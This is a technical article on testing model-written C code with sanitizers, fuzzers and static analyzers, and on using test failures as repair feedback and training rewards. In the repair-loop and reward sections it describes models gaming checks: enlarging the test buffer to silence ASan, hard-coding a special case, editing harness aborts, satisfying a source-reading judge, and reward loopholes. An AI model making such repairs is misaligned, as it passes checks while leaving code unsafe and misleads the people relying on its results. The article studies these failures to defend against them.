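| 10 | 11 | prints ten letters, no report |
| 15 | 16 | prints fifteen letters, no report |
| 16 | 17 | ASan stops at `out[n] = '\0'` |
| 17 | 18 | ASan stops inside `memcpy` |

The function has the same bug in all four runs. A test suite with ordinary names would pass under both sanitizers, and a model could truthfully report that its code is "sanitizer-clean". For `n` = 16 the report has this form, shortened here:

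```text
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
WRITE of size 1
    #0 in read_name name.c:7
    #1 in main test_name.c:17
0 bytes after 16-byte region
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 in malloc
    #1 in main test_name.c:13
```

It gives the faulty line, the size of the buffer, how far outside it the write landed, and where the program allocated it.

### How ASan detects a bad access

ASan reserves part of the program's address space as shadow memory, in which one byte describes eight bytes of ordinary memory. A shadow value of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes. A value from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, counting from the start. A negative value means it may use none, and the specific value indicates why. Marking memory as unusable is called poisoning.

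Before each read or write, the compiler inserts a check. Microsoft gives it in roughly this form:

```c
k = *((addr >> 3) + offset);
if (k != 0 && (addr & 7) + size > k)
    report(addr);
```

`addr >> 3` divides the address by eight, and adding a fixed `offset` gives the address of its shadow byte. `addr & 7` is the position of the access within its eight-byte group.

For a 10-byte array from `malloc`, the shadow bytes are `00 02`, because the program may use all of the first eight bytes but only two of the next eight. A one-byte write at index 9 is at position 1 in the second group. ASan allows it because 1 + 1 is not greater than 2. At index 10 the position is 2, and 2 + 1 is greater than 2, so ASan reports the write. ASan also reports any access to a poisoned group, because its shadow byte is negative and the sum is always greater.

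ASan also puts poisoned gaps, called redzones, on either side of each heap or stack object and after each global one. Without them, an access at index 16 of the array would land in whatever the program had stored next. Heap redzones range from 16 to 2,048 bytes and grow with the object, while a stack object has 32 bytes before it and at least 32 after it (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *TECH-ASAN*). In the name reader's test, the 16-byte buffer's shadow is `00 00`, followed by the redzone. The terminating zero of a 16-letter name falls on the first byte of that redzone.

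ASan also replaces standard functions such as `memcpy` with versions that check the whole range before copying, so the run with `n` = 17 stops inside `memcpy`.

To catch lifetime errors, ASan poisons each heap object when the program frees it and holds the memory back from reuse in a 256-megabyte queue. If the program accesses the object through an old pointer while the memory is queued, ASan reports the error. Once enough later frees push the object out of the queue, `malloc` can reuse the memory, and ASan may miss an access through the old pointer.

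Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues (2012) reported in *AddressSanitizer* that Google's ASan slowed programs by 73 percent on average and found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser. LLVM's AddressSanitizer now typically slows programs by a factor of two, which is acceptable for nearly any test suite.

### Overruns that ASan accepts

The check asks whether the program may use an address at all. It doesn't ask whether this particular pointer should reach it. Suppose the caller keeps the name inside a larger structure:

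```c
struct user {
    char name[16];
    int  is_admin;
};

struct user *u = calloc(1, sizeof *u);   /* 20 bytes */
read_name(u->name, packet);
```

ASan puts redzones around the whole 20-byte structure but not between its fields, so the structure's shadow bytes are `00 00 04`. With `n` = 16, the terminating zero lands in the first byte of `is_admin`. With `n` = 17, the seventeenth letter lands there. If that letter is an "a", `is_admin` is then 97 on an ordinary little-endian machine, and any code that tests it for a nonzero value treats the user as an administrator. ASan reports nothing for names of 16 to 19 letters. At 20 letters, the terminating zero falls outside the structure and causes a report.

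The easiest fix is to test the function with a heap buffer of exactly the stated capacity, as `test_name.c` does, so that the redzone starts at the first byte past the end. If the stated capacity is 16 bytes, a test that declares `char out[64]` to be safe hides overruns of up to 48 bytes.

An access can also jump over a redzone. The name reader can't do this, since it writes from the start of the buffer without gaps, but a parser with a line like `out[packet[1]] = packet[2];` can. If another live buffer happens to start 32 bytes after `out`, memory looks like this:

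```text
bytes     0-15     16-31      32-47
shadow    00 00    redzone    00 00
          out                 another buffer
```

When `packet[1]` is between 16 and 31, ASan reports the write. When it is 32, the shadow value is 0, so ASan reports nothing and the program changes the other buffer.

Attackers can use this. *PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026) describes a critical flaw of this kind in ImageMagick, a widely used image tool (CVE-2025-57807). The program could move its write position far past the end of a buffer. On the next write, it enlarged the buffer by the length of the new data, ignoring the distance skipped, and then wrote at the distant position. The researchers steered that write into a second live heap object. After they made modest adjustments for ASan's different heap layout, ASan did not report the write.

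Model-written parsers often contain a cast such as `*(uint32_t *)(packet + off)`, which reads four bytes. If `packet` has 8 bytes and `off` is 6, the read runs two bytes past the end. ASan accepts it because the inserted check reads only the shadow byte for the group where the access starts, and that byte is 0. UBSan reports it because the address isn't a multiple of 4, which makes the cast undefined behavior. This is a good reason to build with both sanitizers.

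Compilers can also cause sanitizers to miss errors. Li and Su (2024), in *UBFUZZ*, generated programs with known errors and, over five months, found 31 bugs in GCC's and LLVM's sanitizers that let errors go unreported. In one, which GCC's developers have since fixed, GCC's ASan caught a stack overflow with optimization off (`-O0`) but missed it at `-O2`. The optimizer can also delete a bad access before ASan adds its checks. The built program then no longer contains the error, though a build with other options still might. Running the tests once at `-O0` and once at the release build's optimization level takes little extra work and can catch some of the errors missed in either way.

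### What UBSan and MemorySanitizer add

UBSan checks operations, so it can report a wrong number before the program uses it as an address. Its bounds check needs a known array size. In a function that can see the structure's definition, it would catch `u->name[n] = '\0'` with `n` = 16, which fills part of the gap above. It can't catch `out[n]` in the name reader, because `out` is a raw pointer.

Several of the length mistakes that models make are legal C, and the standard option leaves them out. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* lists separate checks for them:

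| Code | What goes wrong | Check | In `-fsanitize=undefined`? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `n - 1`, with `n` the smallest `int` | signed overflow | `signed-integer-overflow` | yes |
| `name[i]`, with `char name[16]` in view | index out of range | `bounds` | yes |
| `off + n > len`, all 32-bit unsigned | the sum wraps | `unsigned-integer-overflow` | no |
| `memcpy(out, p, len)`, with `len` equal to -1 | becomes a huge size | `implicit-integer-sign-change` | no |
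| `uint32_t size = n * sizeof(int);` | drops the high bits | `implicit-unsigned-integer-truncation` | no |

Adding `-fsanitize=unsigned-integer-overflow,implicit-conversion` turns on the last three in Clang. Some correct code, such as hash functions, lets unsigned arithmetic wrap on purpose, so checking a whole project may produce many harmless reports. The extra checks are probably still worthwhile for a new parser that does arithmetic on lengths from a packet.

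MemorySanitizer (MSan) detects the use of uninitialized memory. It can catch the leak described earlier, in which a program passes the size of its whole array as the packet's length and copies bytes that never arrived into the name. ASan misses this leak because every access is inside the array. If the array was uninitialized before the packet arrived, MSan reports an error when the program makes a decision based on one of those bytes, for example by comparing the name with another. If the array still holds an earlier packet, those bytes are initialized and MSan can't detect the leak.

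MSan can't be used in the same program as ASan, so it needs its own build, with `-fsanitize=memory` in place of the other options. According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*, it slows programs down about threefold and may give false reports unless all the code, including libraries, is compiled with its instrumentation. MSan's runtime handles more than 70 common C library functions, so a small parser with no other dependencies can usually be tested without rebuilding the C library.

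### Writing a fuzz harness

Much of the work of finding the bug is thinking to try 16 letters, which fuzzing makes unnecessary. LLVM's *libFuzzer* describes a fuzzer that comes with Clang and measures which parts of the code each input reaches. The fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new parts and changes them at random to make more.

The fuzzer needs a harness, a function that passes its bytes to the code under test. This one is for the corrected name reader with four parameters:

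```c
/* fuzz_name.c */
#include <stdint.h>
#include <stdlib.h>
#include <string.h>

int read_name(char *out, size_t cap,
              const unsigned char *packet, size_t len);

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size)
{
    char *out = malloc(16);
    if (out == NULL) return 0;

    int r = read_name(out, 16, data, size);

    int valid = size > 0 && data[0] < 16 && data[0] <= size - 1;
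    if (valid != (r == 0)) abort();
    if (valid && memcmp(out, data + 1, data[0]) != 0) abort();
    if (valid && out[data[0]] != '\0') abort();

    free(out);
    return 0;
}
```

libFuzzer puts each input in a heap block of exactly `size` bytes, so `size` is the packet's true length and a redzone begins right after its last byte. A read past the packet therefore causes a report, as does a write past `out`.

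The three lines with `abort` catch errors that stay in bounds, which sanitizers don't detect. Without these lines, a function that rejects every packet would pass, because it never overruns a buffer.

```sh
clang -std=c17 -g -O1 -fsanitize=fuzzer,address,undefined \
  -fno-sanitize-recover=undefined name.c fuzz_name.c -o fuzz_name

mkdir -p corpus
printf '\003Ana'        > corpus/valid
printf '\310Ana'        > corpus/false_length   # claims 200
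printf '\020%016d' 0    > corpus/sixteen        # 16 characters
./fuzz_name -max_total_time=300 corpus
```

The fuzzer starts from the files in `corpus`, and LLVM recommends a varied mix of valid and invalid ones. It helps to include separate files for values at a limit, because random changes may take a long time to produce a particular number. The fuzzer will soon try 16 by chance in a one-byte length, but the chance of hitting any given value in a four-byte length is about one in 4.3 billion. libFuzzer can improve these odds by recording the numbers that the program compares.

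When an input fails, libFuzzer saves it in a file whose name begins with `crash-`. The project should keep every such file:

```sh
mkdir -p tests/crashes
cp crash-* tests/crashes/
./fuzz_name tests/crashes/*
```

The last command runs each saved input once without generating new ones. It takes a fraction of a second and belongs in the ordinary test suite, because a later change by a model can easily bring back an old bug, and the saved input will then fail again.

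libFuzzer's original authors have moved on to another fuzzer, Centipede, and libFuzzer now receives only important fixes. AFL++ is an actively developed alternative that can run the same harness.

### When the model writes the harness too

A model can write the harness, and this is often the most tedious part of fuzzing. But whatever the model misunderstood about the function, it may misunderstand again in the test. Consider this plausible setup:

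```c
unsigned char packet[1500] = {0};
if (size > sizeof packet) size = sizeof packet;
memcpy(packet, data, size);
read_name(out, 16, packet, sizeof packet);   /* wrong length */
```

Copying each packet into a larger zeroed array resembles what a real network program does, but it hides the bug. If a 4-byte packet has a length byte of 12, the parser reads the three letters that are present and then nine zeros from the rest of the array, so no access goes out of bounds. A harness that begins with `if (size == 0 || data[0] > 15) return 0;` is just as bad because it skips invalid packets, which the test needs to include.

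Misreadings of the message format are harder to spot. If the model wrongly treats the length byte as counting itself, both the function and the `abort` conditions will share the error, and the fuzzer can run for a week without reporting it. Ordinary tests that the model derives from its own code can miss the error for the same reason. No study seems to have measured how often this happens, so the concern rests on reasoning alone, but the precautions take little effort.

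One is to write the harness from the function's signature and the format's specification, in a separate session that never receives the function's body. Another is to plant a bug. Deleting `n >= cap` from the name reader and rebuilding should make the fuzzer fail within seconds. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the harness, and its earlier clean runs are not evidence that the code is safe. Planting a different bug, a function that ignores `cap` and compares `n` with a hard-coded 16, shows a limit of the harness above, which can't catch it because it always passes 16 as the capacity. A better version would take the capacity from the input and allocate `out` to match.

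A fuzzer also fails to reach some code. If packets end with a checksum, nearly all random changes make it invalid and the parser rejects the packet at once, so the fuzzing build has to skip the checksum test. Clang can measure which lines the fuzzer has run and which remain untested.

### Fuzzers compared with static analyzers

Static analyzers need no harness or input, which makes them attractive for checking generated code in bulk. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, tested 13 fuzzers and five analyzers on the same 112 known bugs in seven C and C++ projects, including OpenSSL, PHP and SQLite. Each fuzzer had ten 48-hour runs on each project.

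| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Fuzzers only | 33 |
| Analyzers only | 30 |
| Both | 10 |
| Neither | 39 |

The analyzers were much less effective than the table suggests. It shows them finding 40 of the 112 bugs, about as many as the fuzzers' 43 and with almost no overlap, but it credits an analyzer for reporting a similar type of weakness anywhere in the faulty function. The researchers then read all 424 reports in these functions and found that only 35, covering 12 bugs, would lead a reviewer to the real bug. If we add those 12 to the fuzzers' 43, at least 57 bugs escaped every tool.

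The analyzers also produced about 44,000 reports. Only 0.24 percent of those from CodeQL, the best analyzer, matched a known bug, although some of the unmatched reports may point to unrecorded bugs. The fuzzers gave no false alarms, but their bug count is somewhat generous too, because the benchmark marks a bug as found whenever the program reaches the faulty condition, even if ASan would not have reported it.

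The choice of fuzzer mattered little, as AFL++ alone found 37 of the 43 bugs. It used about 58 cents of electricity per bug, compared with 0.4 cents for CodeQL. Hassler and colleagues recommend running analyzers on the new or modified code in every change, which keeps the number of reports manageable. They also recommend fuzzing where computing power allows.

One bug from the study is relevant to the disputed `malloc` line that models write. A 32-bit number in PHP overflowed only on 32-bit machines, and none of the fuzzers could trigger it because they all ran 64-bit builds. A project that ships for 32-bit devices has to fuzz a 32-bit build (`-m32` on a PC).

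These bugs came from human-written code in mature projects. A model's first draft probably contains more shallow errors, which both kinds of tool find more easily, so the proportions may not hold for generated code.

### Analyzers, model checkers and language models

*CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) compares static analyzers, bounded model checkers and language models used as reviewers. Security experts wrote 250 small C programs by hand, averaging 42 lines. The programs cover 25 weaknesses, with six faulty programs and four clean ones for each. The weaknesses include out-of-bounds reads and writes, but also database injection and hard-coded passwords, which model checkers can't detect, so the results don't rank the tools on memory safety alone.

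A tool scores 5 points for reporting the right fault, plus up to 5 more if the weakness is a common one. It earns 2 points for reporting nothing on a clean program and loses 1 for each false alarm. These are some of the results:

| Tool | Kind | Found | Missed | False alarms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | model checker | 53 | 97 | 32 | 661 |
| CBMC | model checker | 18 | 132 | 0 | 536 |
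| CodeQL | analyzer | 45 | 112 | 49 | 634 |
| GCC's `-fanalyzer` | analyzer | 41 | 109 | 93 | 559 |
| Clang Analyzer | analyzer | 13 | 137 | 2 | 381 |
| Splint | analyzer | 23 | 127 | 1,027 | -598 |
| o3-mini | language model | 126 | 36 | 73 | 977 |
| GPT-4o | language model | 136 | 43 | 116 | 954 |
| DeepSeek R1 | language model | 148 | 17 | 166 | 956 |

The Clang Analyzer scored 381, only 181 more than a tool that never reported anything would. ESBMC and CodeQL together scored 814, well above either alone, because they find different bugs.

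The language models' results must have been counted differently from those of most other tools, because found and missed faults add up to 162 for o3-mini and 179 for GPT-4o, although only 150 programs have a fault and none has more than one. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, the models would also gain 5 points for each fault they found and lose 1 for each false alarm, so guessing raised their expected score whenever the chance of being right was above one in six. The false alarms may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the models' judgment.

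All of the models date from early 2025 or before and are out of date. When Dubniczky and colleagues joined several clean programs into one of more than 400 lines, the models raised more false alarms, and most failed to reliably find a single planted fault. This result is probably more lasting. Bayer and colleagues' 2026 tests showed that newer models also miss more memory errors in longer programs. A language model is therefore a useful extra reviewer for one short function but a poor replacement for running the code.

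### Sanitizers that track the object

Two sanitizers from 2026 detect accesses that jump over a redzone by checking which object a pointer belongs to. PTSan, by Davis and colleagues, gives each object a number and stores it in the upper 16 bits of every pointer to that object, which ordinary 64-bit addresses don't use. A table holds each object's start and size. When the program computes `out + 32`, the new pointer keeps the number for `out`, so PTSan checks the address against the limits of `out` and reports the error even if the address belongs to another live buffer. PTSan caught the ImageMagick write that ASan missed.

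On the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark programs, PTSan added 57.2 percent to the run time, roughly half of what ASan added on the same machine. PTSan increased memory use by 1.4 percent, while ASan more than tripled it. PTSan supports at most 65,536 live objects at a time, and about 91 percent of the 167 programs in another test collection stayed within that limit. It does not protect the fields inside a structure, so it would still miss the overrun into `is_admin`.

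*MallocSan* (Belkhiri, Dagenais and Lamothe, 2026) uses a similar number in the pointer but needs no source code. The tool replaces `malloc` when the program starts and returns pointers that the processor can't use directly. The first time an instruction uses such a pointer, the processor raises a fault, and MallocSan checks the access against the object's limits. It then usually patches the instruction so that later checks don't need the fault. This suits generated code that calls a closed-source library, which ASan can't instrument. MallocSan covers only heap objects, and programs took 4.82 times as long on seven SPEC benchmarks, compared with 18.55 times for Valgrind's Memcheck, the established tool for unmodified programs.

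### What to ship

The test build is still unsuitable for customers. LLVM warns that ASan's runtime library was not written with security in mind and may weaken the finished program. For example, an environment variable can set the file where ASan writes its log. If a program runs with administrator rights, an ordinary local user could use that setting to write where they have no permission. Nagy (2016) warned of the danger in *Address Sanitizer local root* after projects, including the Tor Project with its "hardened" browser, had begun to ship ASan builds as a form of protection.

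UBSan has a version for production. According to eugenis (2017), in *Minimal runtime for UBSan*, the LLVM change that introduced it, the smaller library has no log file option and prints no stack traces, which leaves an attacker less to work with. A build can also do without any library and halt at the failed check:

```sh
clang -O2 -fsanitize=bounds,signed-integer-overflow \
  -fsanitize-trap=bounds,signed-integer-overflow -c name.c
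```

This stops bad indexes into arrays of known size but doesn't protect `out[n]`, which needs spans or the compiler's bounds annotations in a production build. Stack canaries and fortify source limit some of the damage from the remaining errors.

A project can add GWP-ASan to help catch heap errors that testing missed. It places a small random sample of heap objects next to memory that the processor blocks the program from accessing. Because it samples so few objects, it will rarely catch a given overrun on one machine, but with enough users, a recurring overrun should eventually hit a sampled object and produce a report.

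## Feeding test failures back to the model

A sanitizer report often gives a model enough detail to correct code it got wrong the first time. A repair loop sends the report back to the model, asks for a corrected program and tests the new version.

### The steps

1. The model writes the function from a prompt that gives its signature and the size of each buffer.
2. A script builds the function with sanitizers, then runs the ordinary tests, every saved crash input and a fuzzer for a fixed time.
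3. If anything fails, the script returns the failing input, the sanitizer's report and the rule that the code broke.
4. The model revises the function but has no permission to edit the tests.
5. The script repeats all of step 2, including the tests that passed before.
6. The loop stops when a full pass finds no failure. After a fixed number of rounds it stops anyway, and a person takes over.

*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested four existing repair tools and a plain chat-style loop for up to ten repairs, using three inexpensive models. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain, and there was almost none after five to seven. In the plain loop, the first repair raised the share of completed tasks by 267 percent, the fifth by 6 percent and the tenth by nothing. The design of the tool and its feedback affected the results more than the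 choice of model. Four rounds is a sensible starting limit for a C parser, but nobody has shown that it is the right one, and the study used general programming tasks without security tests.

### One round on the name reader

Suppose the model's first answer is the four-parameter name reader with one familiar miscount, `n > cap` where it needs `n >= cap`:

```c
if (n > len - 1 || n > cap) return -1;
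```

The fuzzer's starting file with a 16-character name triggers the error at once, and the script returns this:

```text
Input: 17 bytes, 0x10 followed by sixteen times 0x30
Call: read_name(out, 16, packet, 17)
AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow, WRITE of size 1
    #0 in read_name name.c:10
0 bytes after 16-byte region, allocated at fuzz_name.c:11
Rule: return -1 and write nothing if n >= cap.
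```

The report points to the line that writes the terminating zero and to the harness line that allocates the buffer, and a change to either can silence ASan. The bad repair enlarges the buffer in the harness:

```c
char *out = malloc(32);    /* was malloc(16) */
```

ASan now reports nothing because the function writes at most 17 bytes, which fit in the oversized test buffer. A loop that checked only for sanitizer errors would end here with a clean result, even though the function could still overrun any real caller's 16-byte buffer. The harness from the previous section catches the bad repair because it also aborts when the function accepts a 16-character name. If the model could edit the harness, its next repair might delete that `abort`.

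Another bad repair stays inside `name.c`. Adding the line `if (n == 16) return -1;` gets past the harness, as the hard-coded limit in the previous section did. The correct repair adds one character:

```c
if (n > len - 1 || n >= cap) return -1;
```

The script then reruns everything. The 17-byte packet must now return -1, and a 15-letter name must still work. If the model had overcorrected to `n + 1 >= cap`, the sanitizers would have reported no errors, but the harness would have aborted on the 15-letter name.

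Agents make the same kind of bad repair in real software. *PatchBench* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds read that ASan reported in a virtual machine. The cause was in the compiler that packs the virtual machine's arguments. An agent's patch stopped the crash, but the compiler could still produce malformed output.

### FALCON and its probes

A model can also write the attacks, but it must supply both a dangerous input and the correct response to it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system in which the attacker model supplies only the input.

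The attacker receives the task description and the changed code and writes five to ten probes for each changed function. A probe is a short script that calls the function with a hostile input and records what happens. The attacker may not state an expected result or read the project's tests.

Some probes don't test the code they target. A probe for `read_name` might define its own version of the function, or overrun a buffer itself and record the crash. FALCON's faithfulness checks discard such probes. Nine rules apply before the probe runs and reject, for example, a probe that redefines its target. Three more examine the record of the run to confirm that the target ran and caused the event. Of 24,515 probes for Python projects, the checks discarded 11.4 percent, most of them after the run. For other languages, including C, the nine initial rules only match text patterns and can miss a probe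 that replaces its target in an unusual way.

FALCON then judges the remaining records. It immediately counts a crash from a memory error or an abort by a sanitizer as a violation. Otherwise, 21 detectors check for signs of particular attacks, such as an injected command reaching the system shell. A language model classifies the unresolved cases from the record and the task description, without access to the code. None of the 21 detectors covers bounds errors, integer overflow or null pointers, so for memory errors in C, FALCON depends mainly on the crash check, which is much weaker if the build has no sanitizer.

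If FALCON finds a violation, the coding model receives the probe, the record and the reason, and revises its code.

### Four kinds of feedback compared

Le and colleagues tested the loop on the 119 tasks of CWEval, with GPT-5.4 mini as coder, attacker and judge. The loop had five rounds, counting the first answer as round 1, and no part of it had access to CWEval's own tests. The share of tasks with code that was both functional and secure rose from 61.34 percent (73 tasks) to 86.55 percent (103 tasks). The researchers repeated the experiment with three other kinds of feedback. The table compares the gain in the share of programs approved under each kind of feedback with the gain on CWEval's hidden tests, in percentage points.

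| Feedback | Gain by its own verdicts | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL's findings | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model judging the source code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Model-written tests with expected outputs | +11.8 | -1.7 |

The code-writing model learned to satisfy the model that judged its source code, but the number of working, secure programs it produced did not increase. Judging a program from the record of a run seems to be easier than judging it from source code. GPT-5.2's verdicts matched known answers 88 percent of the time when it read records and 61 percent when it read source code.

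CodeQL's small gain fits other evidence about analyzers. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that on one benchmark between 62 and 87 percent of working programs failed a security test, while the analyzers flagged only about 5 percent. On another benchmark they flagged at least three quarters of all working programs, secure or not. *SPLASH* (2026) offers an explanation for the misses, which is that analyzer rules match dangerous code, so they often have nothing to match when the flaw is a missing check.

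CWEval has 31 tasks in C. These are the numbers that GPT-5.4 mini solved correctly and securely:

| Feedback | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 20 | 26 | 27 | 28 |
| CodeQL's findings | 20 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| A model judging the source code | 20 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Model-written tests with expected outputs | 20 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Most of FALCON's gain came from the first revision. Model-written tests helped slightly in C but hurt overall because of losses in Go, JavaScript and Python. With FALCON, the larger GPT-5.4 solved 29 C tasks, up from 20. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 25 without a feedback loop.

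These C results do not show how many bounds errors the loop removed. The 31 tasks cover 27 weaknesses, including unsafe file paths and unescaped web text, and Santos de Moura and colleagues found that models already did best on CWEval's memory-safety tasks. On SecCodeBench-V2, a benchmark drawn mostly from real vulnerabilities, FALCON's gains were smallest in C++ among the five languages for all three models tested. GPT-5.4 mini's rate rose from 56.7 to 58.3 percent in C++ and from 50.0 to 92.3 percent in Python. One possible reason is that the 21 detectors, which mostly concern web and system attacks, account for much of the gain in Python but little in C++.

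### Analyzer findings returned to models writing C

In *Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2026) studied only C code. They adapted 100 beginner-level Python tasks and gave them to four open models that are now out of date: Llama 3 in two sizes, Gemma 7B and Mixtral. All four models produced code that compiled for 89 of the tasks, leaving 356 programs. The researchers then ran two repair loops of up to six rounds each.

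In one loop where the model received a failed test, Llama 3 70B repaired 92 of the 155 incorrect programs and Gemma repaired 20. Some models added a special case for each failed test and never found the general rule, like the `n == 16` repair above.

In the other loop, the model received a finding from Infer, Meta's static analyzer, with its type, severity and line number. Infer had reported 44 findings, including 5 false alarms, and each model tried to repair all of them. Llama 3 70B and Mixtral each removed 39, or 89 percent.

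Telling Llama 3 8B the location of a fault made a large difference. It recognized 1 of 25 faults when the researchers asked whether programs contained a named type of fault, but removed 29 of 44 when it received Infer's findings.

"Removed" means only that Infer stopped reporting the problem, not that the function still worked. Infer also cannot analyze a file that does not compile, and some of Gemma's repairs broke the build, so a loop has to treat a missing analysis report as a failure. The result is also weak evidence about overruns, because about half of the findings concerned null pointers and the three buffer overruns reported in Llama 3 8B's code were false alarms.

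### When the test is wrong

All of *SCGAgent*'s results concern C, because its evaluation used only CWEval's 31 C tasks. After applying each of its security guidelines, the agent runs unit tests that the model itself wrote, to check that the code still works. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model:

| Setup | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.1% | 60.6% |
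| With guidelines | 80.6% | 69.9% |
| Guidelines and tests, may revise only the code | 72.0% | 63.4% |
| Guidelines and tests, may revise code or tests | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| Guidelines for the true weakness, and CWEval's own functional tests | 95.7% | 84.9% |

Model-written tests made the code worse until the agent could replace a faulty test. In one case, a test required a function to write text with a zero byte in the middle. The model correctly concluded that the test was wrong because a C string can't contain such text. With GPT-4o and o4-mini, whose tests let more broken programs pass, the full system did 7.8 and 5.1 points worse, respectively, than a one-sentence security reminder.

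This seems to conflict with step 4, which forbids the model from editing tests. A reasonable compromise is to let the model dispute a test of the function's behavior and have a person or a separate session decide. The model should not be able to dispute a sanitizer report of an out-of-bounds write, because no specification makes that write correct.

*AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024) combined a reviewer model with fuzzing, but only for Python. Bandit, a Python analyzer, flagged 59 of 121 programs from GPT-4o alone and 44 from the full system. The fuzzing stage found and fixed crashes in only five programs, so most of the improvement probably came from the reviewer. Python's run-time checks turn most memory mistakes into ordinary errors, so the result is weak evidence about fuzzing C.

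### Using test results as training rewards

A repair loop uses test failures to correct one program, but reinforcement learning can use them to change the model itself. The model writes many answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards on the results of running the code when tests exist. Good tests for vulnerabilities are often unavailable, so researchers also reward similarity to a known fix or use a trained judge.

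Le and colleagues used FALCON for this, with the following reward:

reward = 0.5 × (share of functional tests passed) + 0.5 × *s*

Here *s* is 0 if the crash check or a detector recognized a violation caused by a valid probe, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the name reader has four functional tests, three with ordinary names and one with an empty packet that the function must reject.

| Answer | Tests passed | *s* | Reward |
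|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| No limit on `n`, and a probe overruns the buffer | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Returns -1 for every packet | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.625 |
| `n > cap`, and no probe sets `n` equal to `cap` | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

A useless function scores higher than a working but unsafe one, and an unsafe function gets full marks if no probe reaches its fault.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a different guard against useless answers. An answer earns 2 points if a trained judge model finds no vulnerability in it. An empty program would always pass that test, so the reward also depends on how the answer's length and structure compare with what the model wrote before training. An answer between 30 percent shorter and 50 percent longer earns 1 point, and one outside wider limits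 loses 2. This rule can penalize a good repair of a short function. The original name reader has 6 lines and the corrected one has 10, which is 67 percent longer, so the correction would lose the 2 points it earned for safety.

A static analyzer can also reward the wrong code changes. *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains attacker and defender models against each other, compared an analyzer's verdicts with real exploits on 600 code changes. The analyzer flagged 425 as vulnerable, but no exploit worked on 35 of those, and it missed 19 changes where an exploit worked. An attacker model trained on the analyzer's verdicts would have been rewarded for the 35 false positives.

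Le and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and 7B, and measured how often their code was both functional and secure on 164 tasks outside the training set. They kept the functional half of the reward fixed and varied the security half.

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyzer | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Trained judge | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyzer and trained judge | 38.0% | 56.9% |
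| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and static analyzer | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and trained judge | 52.0% | 77.3% |

Every model's training reward rose, but for the 3B model trained with only the analyzer or only the judge, the rate on the hidden tasks eventually fell while the reward was still rising. The researchers do not split these results by language. To save time, they wrote FALCON's probes once and reused them throughout training, so a model could partly learn to pass those particular probes.

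Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, concentrate on C and C++. Their Vul2Safe framework uses a model to repair real vulnerable functions, checks the repairs with CodeQL and a manual sample, and turns the results into training tasks. The model first learns to detect and repair faults. It then writes code and receives a separate reward for each token, the fragment of text that a model produces in one step:

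reward of a token = ordinary reward + 0.2 if the token belongs to a secure pattern + *g* / *L* if the program is vulnerable

*L* is the number of tokens in the program, and *g* is a negative number that depends on the number and severity of its vulnerabilities. A larger "teacher" model marks the secure patterns and looks for vulnerabilities. This rewards the small part of a program that makes it safe, such as the `>=` in `n >= cap`, whereas an ordinary reward gives one number for the whole answer.

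The researchers compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The table below shows the share of programs in which CodeQL found no problems, and the functional-and-secure rate on CWEval's C and C++ tasks, which is measured by running the code.

| Training | No CodeQL finding | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 75.9% | 28.9% |
| SafeCoder, an earlier training method | 87.2% | 19.2% |
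| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 84.5% | 26.9% |
| Vul2Safe's tasks, no reinforcement learning | 85.9% | 32.7% |
| Vul2Safe's tasks and token-level rewards | 88.7% | 38.5% |

All four methods raised the analyzer's score by at least 8 points, but two lowered the rate on tests that ran the code. Token-level rewards gave the best result on both measures. The gain from 28.9 to 38.5 percent equals five more of the 52 C and C++ tasks.

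The teacher model reads the code without running it, so the paper doesn't test sanitizer results as a reward. The paper's example also has little to do with bounds checking. Both versions of an array lookup function check the index correctly, but the one written by the model trained without token-level rewards ends the program on a bad index instead of returning -1, as the task required.

### What a clean round means

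A clean round means only that none of the inputs tried so far caused a failure. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attack its own CWEval programs. It found a violation in 20.2 percent of tasks with one probe per target, 36.1 percent with the usual five to ten, and 40.3 percent with ten to twenty. *P2Patch* (2026), which repairs vulnerabilities by attacking each patch again, calls its result "bounded hardening, not proof". According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a patch can pass every replayed input and still leave the fault reachable by another path.

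FALCON has a third verdict, "no evidence", for programs that no valid probe has tested. A project's script needs to make the same distinction, because a fuzzer that failed to build or never reached the parser also reports no crashes.

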